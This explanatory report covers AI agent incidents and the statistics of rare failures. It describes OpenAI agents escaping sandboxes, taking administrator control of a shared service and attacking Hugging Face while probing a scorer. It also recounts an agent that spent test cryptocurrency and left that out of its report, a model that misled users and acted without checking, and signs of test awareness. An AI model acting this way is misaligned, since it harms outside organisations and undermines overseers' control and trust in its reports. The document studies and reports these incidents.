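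No outsider told the agents to do this. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

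OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. GPT-5.6's good results against prompt injection are weak evidence about this kind of failure, because the messages came from other agents, not an attacker.

| Safeguard | State during the tests |
|---|---|
| Separate sandboxes and network limits | On, but agents got around both through the shared service |
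| Security alerts | On, but staff let the tests continue or resume |
| Filters for dangerous hacking requests | Off, so that the test would measure the models' full ability |
| The product's standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Absent |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Used mainly for internal coding, not for research tests |

The sandboxes and the network limits looked like two layers, but both depended on the same service, so they were not independent.

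Staff also had several chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests two days later, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

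METR's account has limits. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe such agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

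### Would the product's safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI has since removed the shared service from its research environment, restricted internet access and placed two separate network barriers around high-risk agents. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack the research environment regularly, which is automated red teaming of the infrastructure instead of the model. OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning across far more of its research and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying.

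OpenAI makes three claims about how well such layers would have worked:

- With the product's standing instructions and surrounding software, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold.
- The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- The new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

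The first claim is the most relevant to deployed products, but OpenAI gives only a relative reduction, without the underlying rates. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the setup to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. The other two claims come from running detectors on an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely, so neither is based on a held-out test. METR did not check any of the three claims, because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its investigation.

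A fall anywhere near 100-fold would still be large, and clear instructions to stay within bounds plausibly help. But an alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it, as the June alert showed. A later episode suggests this problem persisted. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a complaint the state filed on 16 November 2026. According to the complaint, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

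OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. This restriction resembles CaMeL's approach of making an action impossible instead of trying to detect it.

### Tests, internal use and customers' products

Other developers have disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured. SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration in a test run by Irregular, a company Meta had hired. Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (2026) describes a milder case, in which an OpenAI research agent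 spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

Agents have also reached government and United Nations websites. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the Australian government and the UN found OpenAI's agents using methods like those in the Hugging Face attack, though less extensively. The agents allegedly scanned one UN data hub over 16,000 times in three months (Hale, 2026).

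| Incident | Where the system was running |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's security tests |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Misconfigured security tests |
| Company hacked by Meta's model | Misconfigured outside security test |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI training run |
| Test cryptocurrency | OpenAI research agent |
| Australian government and UN websites | Unclear from the press accounts |

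None of the incidents with a known setting involved a product that a customer was using, so they are weak evidence of how often deployed agents fail. Customers could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, but the product has safeguards that the tests removed. The incidents do show that a failure rate per customer would leave out some of the harm, because Hugging Face was attacked by agents it was not using.

### A release that internal tests stopped

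In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without checking with them, and used outside tools when that could be risky. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that the model was more deceptive than the previous version. OpenAI cancelled the release even though the model had improved in other ways and was less inclined to avoid work.

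Withholding a model after testing is the most direct way testing can reduce failures, because the model never reaches customers. The accounts credit internal tests in general, so the case supports testing before release more than it supports automated red teaming in particular.

Nobody can count the failures that the decision avoided. If customers would have given the model N tasks, the number is

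failures avoided = N × (failure rate of GPT-6.1 − failure rate of the model used instead)

The second rate matters because customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, which also fails sometimes. Suppose they would have given 100 million tasks to GPT-6.1, and it would have failed severely on three in a million, compared with two in a million for GPT-6 Astra. Cancelling the release would then have avoided 100 severe failures. If the true difference were one in ten million, it would have avoided ten. Internal tests cannot supply these rates because they use tasks chosen to provoke failure, and GPT-6.1 was never released, so its failure rate in ordinary use could not be measured.

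The benefit of cancelling GPT-6.1 also depends on the model released next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led to GPT-6.1's cancellation. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show whether the new model is better or worse than GPT-6.1.

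OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi argues that such tests will become more misleading, so developers whose scores stay the same are falling behind. That would be true if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the quoted passages include no measurement of how much its behaviour changes. Until someone measures that, tests may underestimate the failure rate by an unknown amount.

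### Why lists of incidents give no rate

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI admitted it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing." According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

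These totals count different things. One loss of control can affect several organisations or none, so 80 losses of control are not 80 successful attacks. The Hugging Face break-in is one incident, but about 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

Calculating a rate also requires the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 700 attackers were between 1% and 7% of them. That range applies only to tests with impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a working message board. For the 80 losses of control, there is not even a rough total of the agents run. The rate would be 8 per million if OpenAI had run 10 million agents, and 0.08 per million if it had run a billion.

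Reporting is uneven too. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for misconduct. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He has a point, since a developer that searches less will find less misconduct. But OpenAI has also been slow to disclose incidents, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026).

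The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigations to establish, including which models were involved and which safeguards were active. Those facts would at least let researchers separate failures in tests from failures in products. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun a pilot programme giving METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to its internal systems. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

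The use of agents is also growing, so yearly totals would not be comparable even if reporting were complete. The same is true of yearly totals for AI in court filings.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

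(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total.

Showing that a rate has fallen takes far more trials, because both versions have an uncertain rate. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of trials in each group is

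n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, the formula gives about 4.7 million interactions per group, and another standard approximation gives 4.6 million. The tester would expect about 47 failures in the group with the higher rate and 23 in the other. If both rates were ten times lower, each group would need ten times as many interactions.

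Both calculations assume that trials are independent. The July agents were not, since one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others. If trials come in groups of 100 and the correlation between results within a group is 0.1, each trial is worth about a tenth as much, because the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

The comparison would then need about 51 million interactions per version.

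A large developer has enough real traffic to measure rare failures. It could randomly assign users to the old and new versions and test both on the tasks customers actually bring. But the failures would be difficult to recognise. Anthropic could measure how often its filters refused real requests because software records every refusal, but when an agent quietly deletes the wrong file, nothing labels the deletion as a failure.

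One way to estimate the rate of severe failures is to have people review everything a monitor flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose a monitor flags 5,000 of 10 million interactions, and reviewers confirm 50 severe failures. They also check 10,000 unflagged interactions and find none. By the 3/n rule, which gives a 95% confidence bound, up to 3 in 10,000 of the unflagged interactions could still be severe failures, or about 3,000 in total. The true number could be anywhere from 50 to about 3,050. Reviewers would need a much larger sample, or the monitor's miss rate from another source, to tell whether an update had halved the failure rate.

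### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

Testers can learn more from each query by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour on one attempt. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts will usually look safe when a tester tries it once, but its elicitation probability still reflects the risk.

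The forecast has four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries, for example 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one. The tester can generate many answers per query or, for a specific answer, read its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score s to the share of queries that exceed it: log(share above s) = a × s + b.
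4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. With 100,000 queries, the riskiest should score about as high as the point that only one query in 100,000 exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks to two-thirds of its previous value.

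| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

One attempt at each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly produce no failures. Yet the method predicts that, among 100,000 queries, one would fail about once in 60 attempts. Researchers can use the same line to forecast how many queries would fail more often than a chosen rate, or the chance of at least one failure if users try each query once.

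Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024, using automatically generated requests for help with dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

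The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Developers can use such a forecast to learn that a model with a clean test record may fail after release, but it is far too imprecise to confirm that an update cut the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Confirming that still requires millions of interactions.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, although many different answers could be harmful. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of attempts. Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, but they acknowledge that a model may behave differently on an open-ended task.

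The method may also make automated red teaming more efficient. A tester with a fixed budget can run many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with a stronger one. The forecasts were right about which option was better in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

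These forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, or customers who start using it for something new. They also did not check forecasts beyond about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and a popular product handles billions a day. A developer can partly address these problems by repeating the forecast on recent traffic after release.

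The assumption failed badly in the Hugging Face break-in. The first agents to leave messages changed the conditions for every agent that found them. Agents tested in true isolation would have had no messages to find, so extrapolating from their results could not have predicted an attack by 700 agents working together.
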